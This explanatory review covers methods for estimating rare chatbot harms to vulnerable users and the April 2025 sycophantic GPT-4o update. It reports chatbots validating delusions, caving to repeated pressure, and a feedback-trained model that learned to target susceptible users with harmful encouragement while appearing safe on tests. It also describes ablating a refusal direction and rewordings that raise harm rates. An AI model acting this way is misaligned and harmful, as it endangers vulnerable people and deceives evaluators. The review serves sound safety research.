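A harmful reply to a person in a manic episode could take too many forms to list, so the probability of one fixed sentence isn't much use. Someone has to sample whole replies and judge them, which takes a lot of work when harmful ones are rare.

Angell and colleagues make this cheaper with *importance sampling*. They sample from a version of the model that misbehaves more often, and then reduce the weight of each bad reply to reflect how much less likely the original model was to write it. For k sampled replies, the estimate is:

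estimated risk = (1/k) × the sum of h(x) × p(x)/q(x) over all k replies

Here h(x) is 1 if a judge model classifies reply x as harmful and 0 otherwise, p(x) is the probability that the original model produces x, and q(x) is the probability that the less safe version does. Suppose 200 out of 500 replies from the less safe version are harmful, and the original model is 4,000 times less likely to produce each of them. The original model's estimated rate of harmful replies is then 200/500 × 1/4,000, or 1 in 10,000. A direct sample of 500 replies from the original model would contain no harmful ones 95 per cent of the time.

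To create the less safe version, Angell and colleagues compared the model's internal activity on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. They used the average difference as a direction associated with refusing and partly removed it while the model was writing. Removing too much would make the two versions differ so greatly that a few replies with very large weights would dominate the estimate and make it unreliable. The researchers therefore blended the altered model with the original, let the original finish some of the replies, and searched for the combination that gave the steadiest estimates.

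Angell and colleagues tested importance sampling on five small, freely downloadable models, using the 313 harmful requests for which they had also sampled 10,000 replies each. It generally matched the risk estimated directly from those replies with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and they say that 500 samples are enough to estimate a risk of about 1 in 10,000.

The comparison uses 10,000 direct samples, so it can't verify a risk much below 1 in 10,000. The judge can also cause errors. A harmless reply that both versions are equally likely to write has a weight of 1, so wrongly flagging one such reply out of 500 adds 0.2 percentage points to the estimate, which is 20 times the risk in the example above.

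The sycophancy experiment is more relevant to vulnerable users, since the person asking isn't seeking anything harmful. Angell and colleagues asked two of the models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, 20 leading questions, such as whether they agreed that the nine-to-five working day is outdated. This time they steered the models towards flattery. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greatest when sycophantic replies were rare.

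This is good evidence that the method can measure sycophancy such as agreeing with an opinion about office hours, but not that it can measure the kind that harms people, such as agreeing that someone no longer needs sleep. The researchers chose leading questions because ordinary ones would almost never produce a sycophantic reply. The method also requires access to a model's weights, so OpenAI could use it on ChatGPT but outside researchers could not.

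### When vulnerable people are missing from the test

Both methods help when a test has too few trials, but not when it leaves out the people at risk. Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts resemble deployment prompts, and in their experiments they drew both from the same generator.

If a developer draws 1,000 test messages at random from ordinary ChatGPT traffic, the expected number that show signs of psychosis or mania is 0.1, based on OpenAI's estimate of 0.01 per cent. The ten highest scores would almost certainly come from other people. Those scores could fit a straight line perfectly, and a forecast based on that line could still miss a sharp rise in risk that begins only with people who show these signs. The developer would need about 100,000 messages to expect ten from such people.

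Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past usage or from a small beta test. Past usage looks more promising for rare users, because a beta test with 10,000 people would include only about seven with such signs, while a large company's stored conversations include many thousands. The developer could also make a separate forecast for this group, using conversations that a classifier has flagged, so that ordinary users don't determine the slope of the line.

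But many of the flags would be false alarms, and past users may differ from future ones. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a beta test can't account for changes over time. They propose repeating the forecast while the model is in use. This would catch some of these changes, but only after people had been exposed to them.

A small change in wording can greatly alter the risk. Angell and colleagues had the model Grok-3 rewrite 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the models under test. Some rewrites changed the estimated risk by several orders of magnitude. Rewording one request raised Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance of a harmful answer from about one in 8 million to 28 per cent. In a check on 100 requests, the researchers sampled 100 replies to each original and to its riskiest rewrite. Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful reply to 11 per cent of the originals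 and 61 per cent of the rewrites.

The rewrites in this check were the worst of 25, so a typical rewording matters less. But someone who hasn't slept for two nights will phrase things differently from the professional who wrote the test, so a precise estimate for the professional's sentence may not predict that person's risk well.

Angell and colleagues also used their estimates to accurately predict the worst risk among prompts they had set aside. However, they had randomly split the 7,725 rewrites into a test set and a "deployment" set, so almost every deployment prompt closely resembled one in the test set. Predicting the worst risk for a new group of users would be much harder.

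### From single replies to long conversations

Both methods score one reply at a time, which suits failures that consist of one clearly dangerous answer. But in a delusional spiral, each reply can be just a little too agreeable, and a judge who sees the replies separately might pass them all.

Even in ordinary failures, the important turns are hard to catch by sampling. In *When Evidence is Sparse* (2026), three language models rated each turn in five collections of failed dialogues and automated tasks for its relevance to the eventual failure. Only 5 to 11 per cent of turns were rated highly, and the first of these typically came 59 to 84 per cent of the way through. A test that stopped halfway would probably have missed the decisive turns, though these failures don't involve psychological harm.

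Either method could estimate the risk of the next reply in a long stored conversation. This would show whether message 500 is riskier than message 5, but not how likely users are to reach message 500.

Angell and colleagues propose extending importance sampling to whole conversations, with a language model simulating the user. They give a formula but haven't tested it. A conversation's weight would be the product of its replies' weights, which quickly becomes unstable as the conversation gets longer. If each weight typically varies by a factor of 2, independently of the others, the product over 100 replies varies by a factor of about 1,000. A handful of conversations could then determine the estimate. The estimate would also depend on how realistically the simulated user behaves, a weakness shared by other tests that use simulated people.

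Other researchers have tried to put an upper limit on the risk of a whole conversation instead of estimating it. *TRACE* (2026) uses the fact that the chance of at least one unsafe reply can't exceed the sum of the chances at each turn. This holds even when the turns influence one another, so there is no need to assume they are independent. But for 1,000 replies with a risk of 0.1 per cent each, the sum is 100 per cent, so the limit is uninformative.

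*Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) starts from a guaranteed minimum chance that each turn is safe. Multiplying these chances gives a guaranteed minimum chance that the whole conversation is safe. If each turn has a 99 per cent guarantee, this falls to 37 per cent after 100 turns and 0.004 per cent after 1,000. The paper reports that grouping similar turns together roughly doubles the guarantee, which would still be less than 0.01 per cent after 1,000 turns.

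In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) study AI agents that must complete a dangerous task in several steps. Testers often start the agent at each step separately and record whether it succeeds. If it never does, how much they can conclude depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. For example, after ten failed attempts at each of four steps, testers can claim with 97.5 per cent confidence that the agent has at most a 1 per cent chance of completing the task in up to 185 attempts if every failure sends it back to the start, but in only 10 attempts if it keeps its progress.

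A delusional spiral is probably closer to the case where progress is kept, though Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues don't discuss users' beliefs. A sensible reply doesn't necessarily undo what the user already came to believe, so testing each stage separately could make the whole process look much safer than it is.

The calculation also requires that the chance of success at each step is never higher in real use than in the test, whatever has happened before. It isn't enough for this to hold on average, because the same vulnerable people may go through every stage of a spiral, and complete spirals would then be far more common than multiplying the averages suggests.

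## Experiments with simulated vulnerable users

A pilot with randomly chosen users includes very few people with signs of psychosis or mania, and it would be unethical to recruit hundreds more to find out which replies worsen their symptoms. Researchers can instead have a language model play such users.

A language model plays the user, based on a description of a person, such as someone who has hardly slept for a week and feels destined for greatness. It answers each reply from the chatbot under test in character, so the conversation can go wrong gradually, as a real one might. A judge, usually another language model, then scores the chatbot's replies against written criteria. Clinicians can help write the descriptions and check the judge by scoring some of the replies themselves.

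### SIM-VAIL

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this kind called SIM-VAIL. Each simulated user has one of five vulnerabilities: depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) or insecure attachment, which involves a strong fear of abandonment. Each also wants one of six things from the chatbot: to have a belief confirmed, to get permission or help for a risky action, to get reassurance, to become close to the chatbot, to play down symptoms, or to glorify an extreme state of mind. Three psychiatrists together wrote 30 profiles, one for each combination.

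Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the users. It was told to stay in character while steering the chatbot towards an unsafe reply, without openly asking for instructions for self-harm, violence or crime. A conversation ended when Claude judged that the chatbot had failed, or after ten turns. Claude held three conversations as each profile with each of nine chatbots from 2024 and 2025, for a total of 810. Judge models rated the conversations on 13 aspects of mental health risk, including an overall score for concerning behaviour from 1 (none) to 10 (clearly harmful).

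The chatbots behaved worst with users who had psychosis or mania and best with those who had OCD. Their replies were worst when users wanted to glorify an extreme state, depend on the chatbot or take a risk. As a control, the researchers simulated psychologically healthy people with the same six aims, and the chatbots scored significantly better. The chatbots therefore reacted worse to the vulnerable users in particular, which a test with only average users would have missed.

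Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with the lowest average score, 1.02, ahead of GPT-5 at 3.02. Grok 4 did worst. Claude had an advantage because Sonnet 4.5 also played the users and related models did the judging. When GPT-5 took over both roles, Claude's score rose to 1.9 but was still the lowest. Newer models generally did better than older ones from the same company, except in the Grok family.

Failures were common. Excluding Claude Sonnet 4.5, at least 518 of the 720 conversations contained a reply that scored 7 or more. The average score rose from turn to turn, most steeply with mania and psychosis. Some conversations stayed safe, some gradually got worse, some went wrong almost immediately and stayed bad, and some recovered.

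Weilnhammer and colleagues attribute the pattern to what they call a vulnerability-amplifying interaction loop, in which a chatbot response that helps most people worsens a particular user's illness. Reassurance, for example, calms an ordinary worry, but a person with OCD may need it again a few minutes later, and repeating it keeps the cycle going. Validation can comfort someone who is sad but confirm the fears of someone who is paranoid. Users with mania and psychosis tended to draw out more overt harms, while those with depression, OCD and insecure attachment drew out more dependence, avoidance and reassurance. This makes the problem harder to fix, because training a chatbot to be more empathetic could reduce one sort of harm and increase the other.

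To test whether one safer reply could improve the rest of a conversation, the researchers replaced the first reply that scored at least 7 on the ten-point scale with a safer one and let the conversation continue. Later replies were safer in all five turns they tracked, but only by about 0.4 points on average. Adjusting every reply may work better. *AI Psychosis* (2026) reports that escalation weakened substantially when the chatbot adjusted its replies using a running score of delusional language in the user's messages.

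The clinical validation is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Twenty-seven doctors rated 375 exchanges, each consisting of one user message and one reply. Their ratings of concerning behaviour correlated at 0.49 with the judge model's and at 0.41 with one another's, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. So the judge is about as reliable as another doctor, but doctors don't agree very closely on what counts as a worrying reply. None of the ten doctors who gave a specialty was a psychiatrist. One of the study's own psychiatrists also rated a third of the full conversations, and agreed with the judge more closely than the doctors did.

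The doctors found 80 per cent of the simulated messages at least broadly plausible, which suggests the wording was fairly realistic. But they saw each message in isolation, so they couldn't tell whether a real person would have carried on in the same way for ten turns.

### SAFE-Teen

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) varies how the same teenage user reacts, whereas SIM-VAIL varies who the user is. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios about people aged 13 to 17, covering acute danger, medical advice and attachment to the chatbot. When the chatbot offered outside help, for instance, the researchers continued two copies of the conversation, one in which the teenager accepted and one in which the teenager declined. Other copies varied how much the teenager disclosed and whether they pushed back when the chatbot refused something.

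The test covered 18 chatbots, including current ones such as GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, in 32,555 conversations of up to 20 exchanges. GPT-5.6 Terra played the teenagers, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged the replies on 22 safety criteria. Each chatbot went through the scenarios with no added instructions and again with a "teen-aware" prompt. The prompt gave the user's age as between 13 and 17 and instructed the chatbot to put safety first, encourage contact with trusted people, avoid romantic role-play and emotional dependence, and direct anyone in immediate danger to emergency or crisis support.

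The prompt helped every chatbot, but how much it helped depended heavily on the type of failure.

| Criterion | Failure rate without the prompt | Failure rate with the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 43.3% | 24.9% |
| Emotional dependence | 54% | 15% |
| Dangerous substance use | 56% | 22% |
| Romantic or sexual boundary | 26% | 5% |
| Indirect signs of suicide risk | 52% | 52% |

The last row concerns teenagers who show warning signs without mentioning suicide. The rate of failure to respond properly to self-harm also hardly changed, staying close to 75 per cent in the conversations where the subject came up. The prompt worked well where it named something the chatbot should not do. It could not make a chatbot send someone to a crisis line if the chatbot had not treated the message as a sign of danger.

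Scoring explains part of the contrast. Replies about emotional dependence could earn a "partial" rating, and most of the improvement came from replies moving from "fail" to "partial". The share that fully met the criterion rose from about 4 per cent without the prompt to about 18 per cent with it. The criterion for indirect suicide risk had no partial rating, so a slightly better reply still counted as a failure. But the criterion for romantic boundaries had no partial rating either, and failures there fell by four-fifths, so scoring can't explain the whole contrast.

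Mock and colleagues counted a chatbot as failing a criterion in a scenario if it failed in any of the copies, so the headline rates don't measure the chance that a teenager's conversation goes wrong. In the conversations that compared accepting and declining outside help, chatbots without the prompt failed 19.9 per cent of the time when the teenager accepted and 23.7 per cent when the teenager declined. Those figures are closer to what a single user would experience, though they come only from difficult scenarios.

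Pushing back mattered more for some criteria. It raised failures on mental health diagnosis by 11.8 percentage points without the prompt, and still by 9.9 points with it. A typical chatbot declined to make a diagnosis at first but gave in after the teenager had asked several times, so a test that stopped at the first refusal would have recorded a pass.

Mock and colleagues also examined the reasoning text that nine of the chatbots produce before they reply. When this text didn't describe the situation as a risk, 66 per cent of replies failed. When it mentioned the risk but didn't include a plan for everything the criterion required, 58 per cent failed. When it did both, 14 per cent failed. Some of this difference may arise because easily noticed risks are also easier to handle. In 6 per cent of cases, the chatbot noted the risk in its reasoning but then put off or skipped a required step,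 almost always because the teenager had already refused help. Accepting a refusal is ordinarily polite, but it is a poor rule when someone is in danger.

Ten clinicians checked 30 conversations and, as in SIM-VAIL, disagreed among themselves. The judge matched their majority view 91 per cent of the time, but most of these matches were about whether a criterion applied at all. Only 58 cases tested whether the judge rated the reply itself as the clinicians did, and agreement there was moderate. No teenagers checked whether the simulated teenagers sounded like real ones.

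### Tests of delusion reinforcement

In *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), an early test of this kind, simulated users moved through set phases. In turns 4 to 6, they voiced their first delusional ideas and looked for confirmation. By turns 7 to 9, they held these ideas more firmly and were coming to confide only in the chatbot. Many of the models tested confirmed the delusions, according to a summary in *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026).

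Researchers can also simulate a user's beliefs mathematically. Moore and colleagues cite *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026), whose title gives its conclusion. An ideal Bayesian revises every belief exactly as probability theory requires.

Suppose a user gives an idea a 10 per cent chance of being true, and assumes that the chatbot agrees with 80 per cent of true ideas and 40 per cent of false ones. Each agreement then doubles the odds that the idea is true. If the user treats the answers as independent, five agreements raise the chance to 78 per cent. But if the chatbot agrees with everything, its answers contain no information about whether the idea is true. The user calculated correctly from a wrong assumption about the chatbot, so a delusional spiral doesn't necessarily require an illness or poor reasoning.

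For *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) wrote 30 messages from a stressed, isolated and sleepless man who slides into psychosis, and sent one a day to each of 15 models in late 2025. The scripted user could not react to the models' replies, but every model received the same messages. Psychology students rated when each model began to describe the man's state in clinical terms. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on day 3, GPT-5.1 Instant on day 7 and GPT-4o on day 22. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro never did. A test of ten messages could not have distinguished GPT-4o from these four models.

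Both GPT-5.1 models eventually treated the messages as signs of a mental health problem, but neither suggested that the man take a break from the chatbot. The Claude 4.5 models suggested one on at least 23 of the 30 days.

It isn't clear which approach is better. Someone who has lost touch with friends might respond badly to a chatbot that keeps sending him away, and Sterna and colleagues call Haiku's early reaction premature. Every model received the story of a man who was becoming ill, so the experiment can't show how often Haiku would send someone who was only tired to a doctor. Each model had only one conversation, and the man wrote the same message on day 20 whatever the chatbot had told him on day 19.

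Moore and colleagues used real conversations instead of an invented user. They took 589 excerpts, averaging about 19 messages, from 18 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots. At each user message, they gave a model the conversation so far and had it write the next reply. A judge then checked the replies for 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or declaring romantic feelings.

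In the original conversations, most of them with GPT-4o, 86 per cent of the chatbots' replies fed delusions. The figure was 16 per cent for GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, and 70 per cent for a version of Grok 4.20 without reasoning. The drop from 86 to 16 per cent exaggerates the progress. The researchers selected these conversations because the original replies were bad, so almost any second attempt would look better. When they ran GPT-4o again, 50 per cent of its replies fed delusions. The drop from 50 to 16 per cent is a fairer measure, and still a large improvement.

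Progress was uneven. GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo, which scored 32 per cent, and larger models did not consistently beat smaller ones. GPT-5.4 actively discouraged self-harm or violence in 63 per cent of the replies scored for this, compared with 5 per cent for a small Qwen model. The judge's labels matched those of human raters about 78 per cent of the time, so small differences between models mean little.

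### Does length itself make replies worse?

OpenAI suggested in August 2025 that length itself weakens a chatbot's safeguards, but this is hard to test with real conversations. According to *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), chatbots claim to be sentient much more often in longer conversations, but such claims may also keep people talking. In SIM-VAIL, replies got worse over ten turns, but the simulated user was also pushing harder, so the decline can't be attributed to length alone.

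Moore and colleagues tested the effect of earlier conversation by keeping the user's latest messages fixed and adding more of the real messages that had preceded them. When a user had expressed suicidal thoughts, chatbots failed to discourage self-harm 41.1 per cent of the time with 350 extra messages, up from 30.0 per cent without them. The longer condition excluded conversations with too few earlier messages, so the two figures may not cover exactly the same cases.

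Extra messages might worsen a chatbot's behaviour simply because they contain bad replies for the model to imitate. The researchers therefore adjusted for how often the same behaviour had appeared in the chatbot's earlier messages. Each additional 100 messages still raised the rate of delusional replies by about 4 percentage points and the rate of romantic or similarly personal replies by about 6, and lowered how often the chatbot discouraged harm by about 4. The researchers found no clear effect on sycophancy or on replies that helped someone cause harm.

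An average over a whole conversation can also hide when a chatbot suggests outside help. Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 in 20-turn conversations with a simulated user who was drifting into delusions or conspiracy theories. In the ChatGPT app, both models suggested outside help about equally often. GPT-4o suggested it mostly in the first few turns and then less and less, while GPT-5 suggested it more often as the conversation went on, when the user presumably had greater need of it.

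None of these tests comes close to the length of a conversation with thousands of messages. They also leave out ChatGPT's memory of earlier chats, which might weaken its safeguards further or help it detect a pattern across chats.

### From a failure in a test to a rate in use

A simulated user may behave in ways that no real person would. In one conversation run by Kirgis and colleagues, the simulated user agreed to call a crisis line and then kept chatting from the ambulance and the hospital. GPT-5 responded positively and didn't seem to treat this as odd. Simulated users are also only as varied as their instructions. SIM-VAIL has no profile for someone who is both manic and grieving, or whose religious beliefs are hard for an outsider to tell from a delusion. Weilnhammer and colleagues accept that their profiles can't cover the full variety of real patients.

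The chatbot tested may also differ from the product people use. Most researchers reach models through an API, a connection for software developers, because it lets them automate thousands of conversations. Kirgis and colleagues had assistants copy messages by hand into the ChatGPT app and compared the results with the API version that OpenAI offered for studying the app's behaviour. GPT-4o suggested outside help 40 times as often in the app. For GPT-5 the gap was smaller, and the app did somewhat worse than the API version. SIM-VAIL, SAFE-Teen and DelusionEval all used APIs, so their failure rates could be too high or too low for the corresponding apps.

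Results can also go out of date quickly. Kirgis and colleagues compared their October 2025 results for GPT-5 with an earlier test of the same API version in August. In August, bad behaviours outweighed good ones by about ten to one. By October, that ratio had roughly reversed, although OpenAI had kept the same name for the model.

Simulated tests can also have too few trials. SIM-VAIL ran each profile three times with each chatbot. If a chatbot fails a certain kind of user in one conversation out of ten, three conversations will miss the failure 73 per cent of the time. Testers can easily fix this by running more conversations, which they can't do with real patients.

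A test with simulated users measures only how often a chatbot fails with those users. To estimate the failure rate in real use, a developer also has to know how common the tested situation is and how closely the simulated users resemble real ones. Suppose a chatbot fails in 30 per cent of simulated conversations with manic users, and one real conversation in 10,000 involves mania (both figures are invented). A service with 100 million conversations a day would then have 3,000 such failures daily. If the simulated users pushed so hard that they caused ten times as many failures as real ones would, the number would be 300.

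Weilnhammer and colleagues call the SIM-VAIL results a "risk floor", which is misleading. The true failure rate among vulnerable users could be lower than the one they measured, because their simulated users were trying to cause failures and the test gave all 30 profiles equal weight, although the profiles may well have missed some failures.

These weaknesses affect estimates of how often failures happen much more than the finding that they happen. Psychiatrists were familiar with mania, psychosis and suicidal thinking long before chatbots, and SIM-VAIL needed fewer than a thousand short conversations to draw out serious failures in most of the models it tested, so developers could have run a similar test before release. They would have been less likely to think of simulating a user who came to believe that the chatbot was sentient and in love with them, because public reports of such cases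 prompted much of this research.

### When training itself singles out vulnerable users

Simulated users can also show how a harmful behaviour develops. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, by rewarding it for approval from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*). Another language model produced the users' feedback. The researchers repeated the process with each updated model until user satisfaction stopped rising.

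In one setting, simulated users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as return to drug use. The model gave sensible advice at first, but when every user rewarded encouragement, it began to encourage them within a few cycles.

The researchers then made most users reward good advice and only a minority reward encouragement. A short background text implied either that a user was gullible and depended on the chatbot or that they made their own decisions. Even when only 2 per cent of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from this text and encouraged their harmful plans, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

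An average over all users would largely hide this behaviour, and the trained models often scored no worse than before training on public tests of sycophancy and toxic language. Simulated users would expose the problem only if their profiles contained the cue the model had learned to respond to.

Two remedies had limited success. Mixing safety examples into the training barely reduced the harmful behaviour but improved the model's scores on safety tests, which could make a developer more confident in a dangerous model. Having another model filter out harmful conversations before training worked somewhat better, but the trained model sometimes learned subtler forms of manipulation instead.

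The experiment was simplified. The model was small even by 2024 standards, each therapy conversation consisted of a single message and reply, and the background text made susceptible users unusually easy to spot. The share of users who OpenAI estimates show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week is also almost 30 times smaller than 2 per cent, and a reward signal from so few people might be too weak to teach a model anything specific about them. But a commercial chatbot learns from far more conversations, and people reveal a lot about themselves over weeks of use.

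Williams and colleagues published their results in November 2024, five months before OpenAI released its faulty ChatGPT update of April 2025.

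## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, which it had launched in May 2024 and revised several times since. The new version was much more sycophantic, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. Among other changes, the company had added a training reward for thumbs-up ratings from real users, much as Williams and colleagues had rewarded their model for approval from simulated users.

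### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, said on X that it had improved the model's intelligence and personality. OpenAI spent the next two days monitoring usage and feedback, while users posted examples of absurd praise. Willison's favourite was about a joke business plan to sell "shit on a stick", which the chatbot called genius.

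Other posts were more worrying. Fortune described a screenshot in which the chatbot enthusiastically encouraged someone who claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) mentions that it praised a user who said they had stopped their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. People tend to share the most striking replies, so these posts can't show how common such replies were. But OpenAI itself described problems beyond flattery, saying that the model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

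By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model's behaviour didn't meet its expectations. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a model receives with every conversation. Willison believes the company removed the line "Try to match the user's vibe", though OpenAI hadn't confirmed this. Changing a system prompt is quicker than retraining a model but affects its behaviour less. On Monday OpenAI began returning all users to an earlier version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable.

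### How the training went wrong

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including the new reward signal, better use of memory and fresher data. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen. A user asks for an opinion on a poor business plan. The primary signal gives an honest reply 8 points and a flattering one 6, while user ratings give the honest reply 5 and the flattering one 9. The primary signal starts with all the weight, and two separate changes each move 20 per cent of the total to user ratings. With either change alone, the honest reply still wins by 7.4 to 6.6. With both, the flattering reply wins by 7.2 to 6.8, a problem that a developer would miss by testing the changes one at a time.

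OpenAI didn't publish the real weights, so outsiders can't tell how much each change contributed. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is the fullest outside account, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. According to the investigation, OpenAI's teams concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Georgetown Law notes that Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, also blamed the original system prompt for unintended effects.

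Researchers had linked human approval to sycophancy well before the update. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in all five AI assistants they tested. In existing data where people had compared pairs of replies, they also found that people were more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's views. People sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

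The effect of such comparisons may be fairly small, however. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of them and found that the preferred replies were only somewhat more validating on average. Ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) adds that it is often unclear whether training strengthens sycophancy because of the reward signal, the method used to optimise it, or both. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard name for training on human judgements.)

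Thumbs-up ratings are probably riskier than comparisons by paid raters. Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the rater who will judge its reply, so it can only learn what pleases raters in general. With users' own ratings, the model can learn to please different people in different ways, especially if it remembers earlier chats. OpenAI says memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it has no evidence that memory increases it broadly.

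The April update flattered users in general. It doesn't seem to have singled out vulnerable people the way the model trained by Williams and colleagues did, so the problem was much easier to notice.

### Why the checks didn't stop it

According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers built many versions of the update, kept a handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, and then A/B tested these with some users. Users preferred the replies of one version, later known inside the company as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily.

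By then, the share of people who returned each day or week had become an important measure at OpenAI. Returning users are a reasonable sign that a product is useful, but here the return rate couldn't serve as an independent check on the ratings, because a flattering chatbot can improve both.

The offline evaluations, including those of the model's behaviour, also generally looked good. But none of the tests OpenAI required for a release measured sycophancy, even though the company's written rules for model behaviour, the *Model Spec*, forbade sycophancy. Its researchers were already working on related problems such as emotional reliance.

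A test for sycophancy wouldn't have needed to be large. If the old version gave a sycophantic reply to 15 per cent of test prompts and the new one to 30 per cent (both figures are invented), about 120 replies from each version would be enough to detect the difference by the standard A/B formula. Detecting a very rare harm, by contrast, requires millions of users.

Only the expert testers noticed a problem, and some of them told OpenAI that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The evaluations and A/B tests had good results, and the company launched the update despite the testers' impressions. It later called this the wrong decision.

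Accounts differ on how specific the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to validate users and to keep conversations going. Three employees told them the team had created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never entered the formal test results, but then OpenAI's statement omits how much its staff knew.

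The A/B test results also conflicted with the public reaction. One possible reason is that praise that is pleasant in one reply becomes irritating by the twentieth, so people who compare two replies side by side won't notice the problem. The loudest critics online may also have had different tastes from the average user, and some were deliberately testing the chatbot. One asked it mockingly about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", and it replied that the idea had potential. An A/B test that counts ratings would give such an exchange no extra weight, but one absurd reply can reach a huge audience on social media.

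### What OpenAI promised and what it did

OpenAI published a short explanation soon after the rollback and a longer one on 2 May. Together they contain more than a dozen promises, some vague. Georgetown Law complained in July 2025 that the company had released no technical details of its fixes and hadn't arranged independent verification. Later documents show that OpenAI kept several of the main promises.

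| Promise | What followed |
|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before release | OpenAI published results for GPT-5 in August 2025 |
| Train models to be less sycophantic | OpenAI used a sycophancy score as a reward signal for GPT-5 |
| Extend testing beyond sycophancy | OpenAI introduced tests for emotional reliance in October 2025 |
| Let users choose between personalities | OpenAI added styles such as "Friendly" and controls for warmth and enthusiasm |
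| Let volunteers try some updates early, in an "alpha" phase | Unclear |
| Block launches over bad behaviour even if the metrics look good | Hard to verify, since outsiders may never hear of a blocked launch |
| Give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback | Unclear |

The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety document for the model that replaced GPT-4o as the default, reports a drop in sycophancy. On an offline test where lower scores are better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145 and the standard version of GPT-5 scored 0.052. In random samples of replies from early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69 per cent less common with GPT-5 among free users and 75 per cent less common among paying users.

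The offline result calls for some caution because OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to do well on a sycophancy score, and a model can learn to score well without improving as much in other ways. The A/B figures are more convincing because they come from real conversations, though OpenAI called them preliminary and didn't say how common sycophancy was beforehand. They are also averages over all replies, so they provide very little information about people in a manic episode.

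Two months later, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compared the August version of ChatGPT's default model with an October update. OpenAI had worked on the update with more than 170 mental health experts, and reports that it cut replies falling short of the desired behaviour by 65 to 80 per cent.

Anthropic and OpenAI also tested each other's public models by agreement in early summer 2025, and Anthropic's tests covered sycophancy (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*). Such an exercise can show how a released model behaves, but not whether OpenAI would now listen to an expert tester who felt that something was off.

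### A common failure and a rare harm

The flattery after the April update was common, although people often cite it as a failure that appeared only at mass scale. Many users could see it in a single reply, and a small test would probably have caught it. It reached the public because OpenAI had no such test and because flattering replies scored well on the measures it trusted.

The possible harm to vulnerable users fits the description better. OpenAI later estimated that, in a different period, 0.07 per cent of weekly users showed signs of psychosis or mania. The same share of the roughly 500 million weekly users at the time of the update would be 350,000 people. The update was available to everyone for about four days, so many of them probably talked to it. Nobody has published an estimate of how many it harmed.

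The rollback didn't end their exposure to a sycophantic chatbot either. OpenAI said the version it restored gave more balanced responses, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries identify it as GG, an update from late March that was also sycophantic. Altman wrote on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic and annoying. OpenAI made GG the default again because returning to a still older version would have meant losing GG's improvements in mathematics, science and coding.

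The first signs of trouble among vulnerable users appeared before the April update. In March, Altman and other executives received a wave of emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. The company then searched conversations for problems like fraud and foreign influence operations, but not for psychological distress, so it couldn't tell how many people were having such conversations.

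The investigation found nearly 50 people who had gone through mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. Families have also sued OpenAI over deaths they allege GPT-4o contributed to. Because reporters looked for these cases, the cases can't show how often such crises happen or whether the chatbot caused them. They also span months, and a version available for four days can't explain a crisis that began in March or deepened in June.

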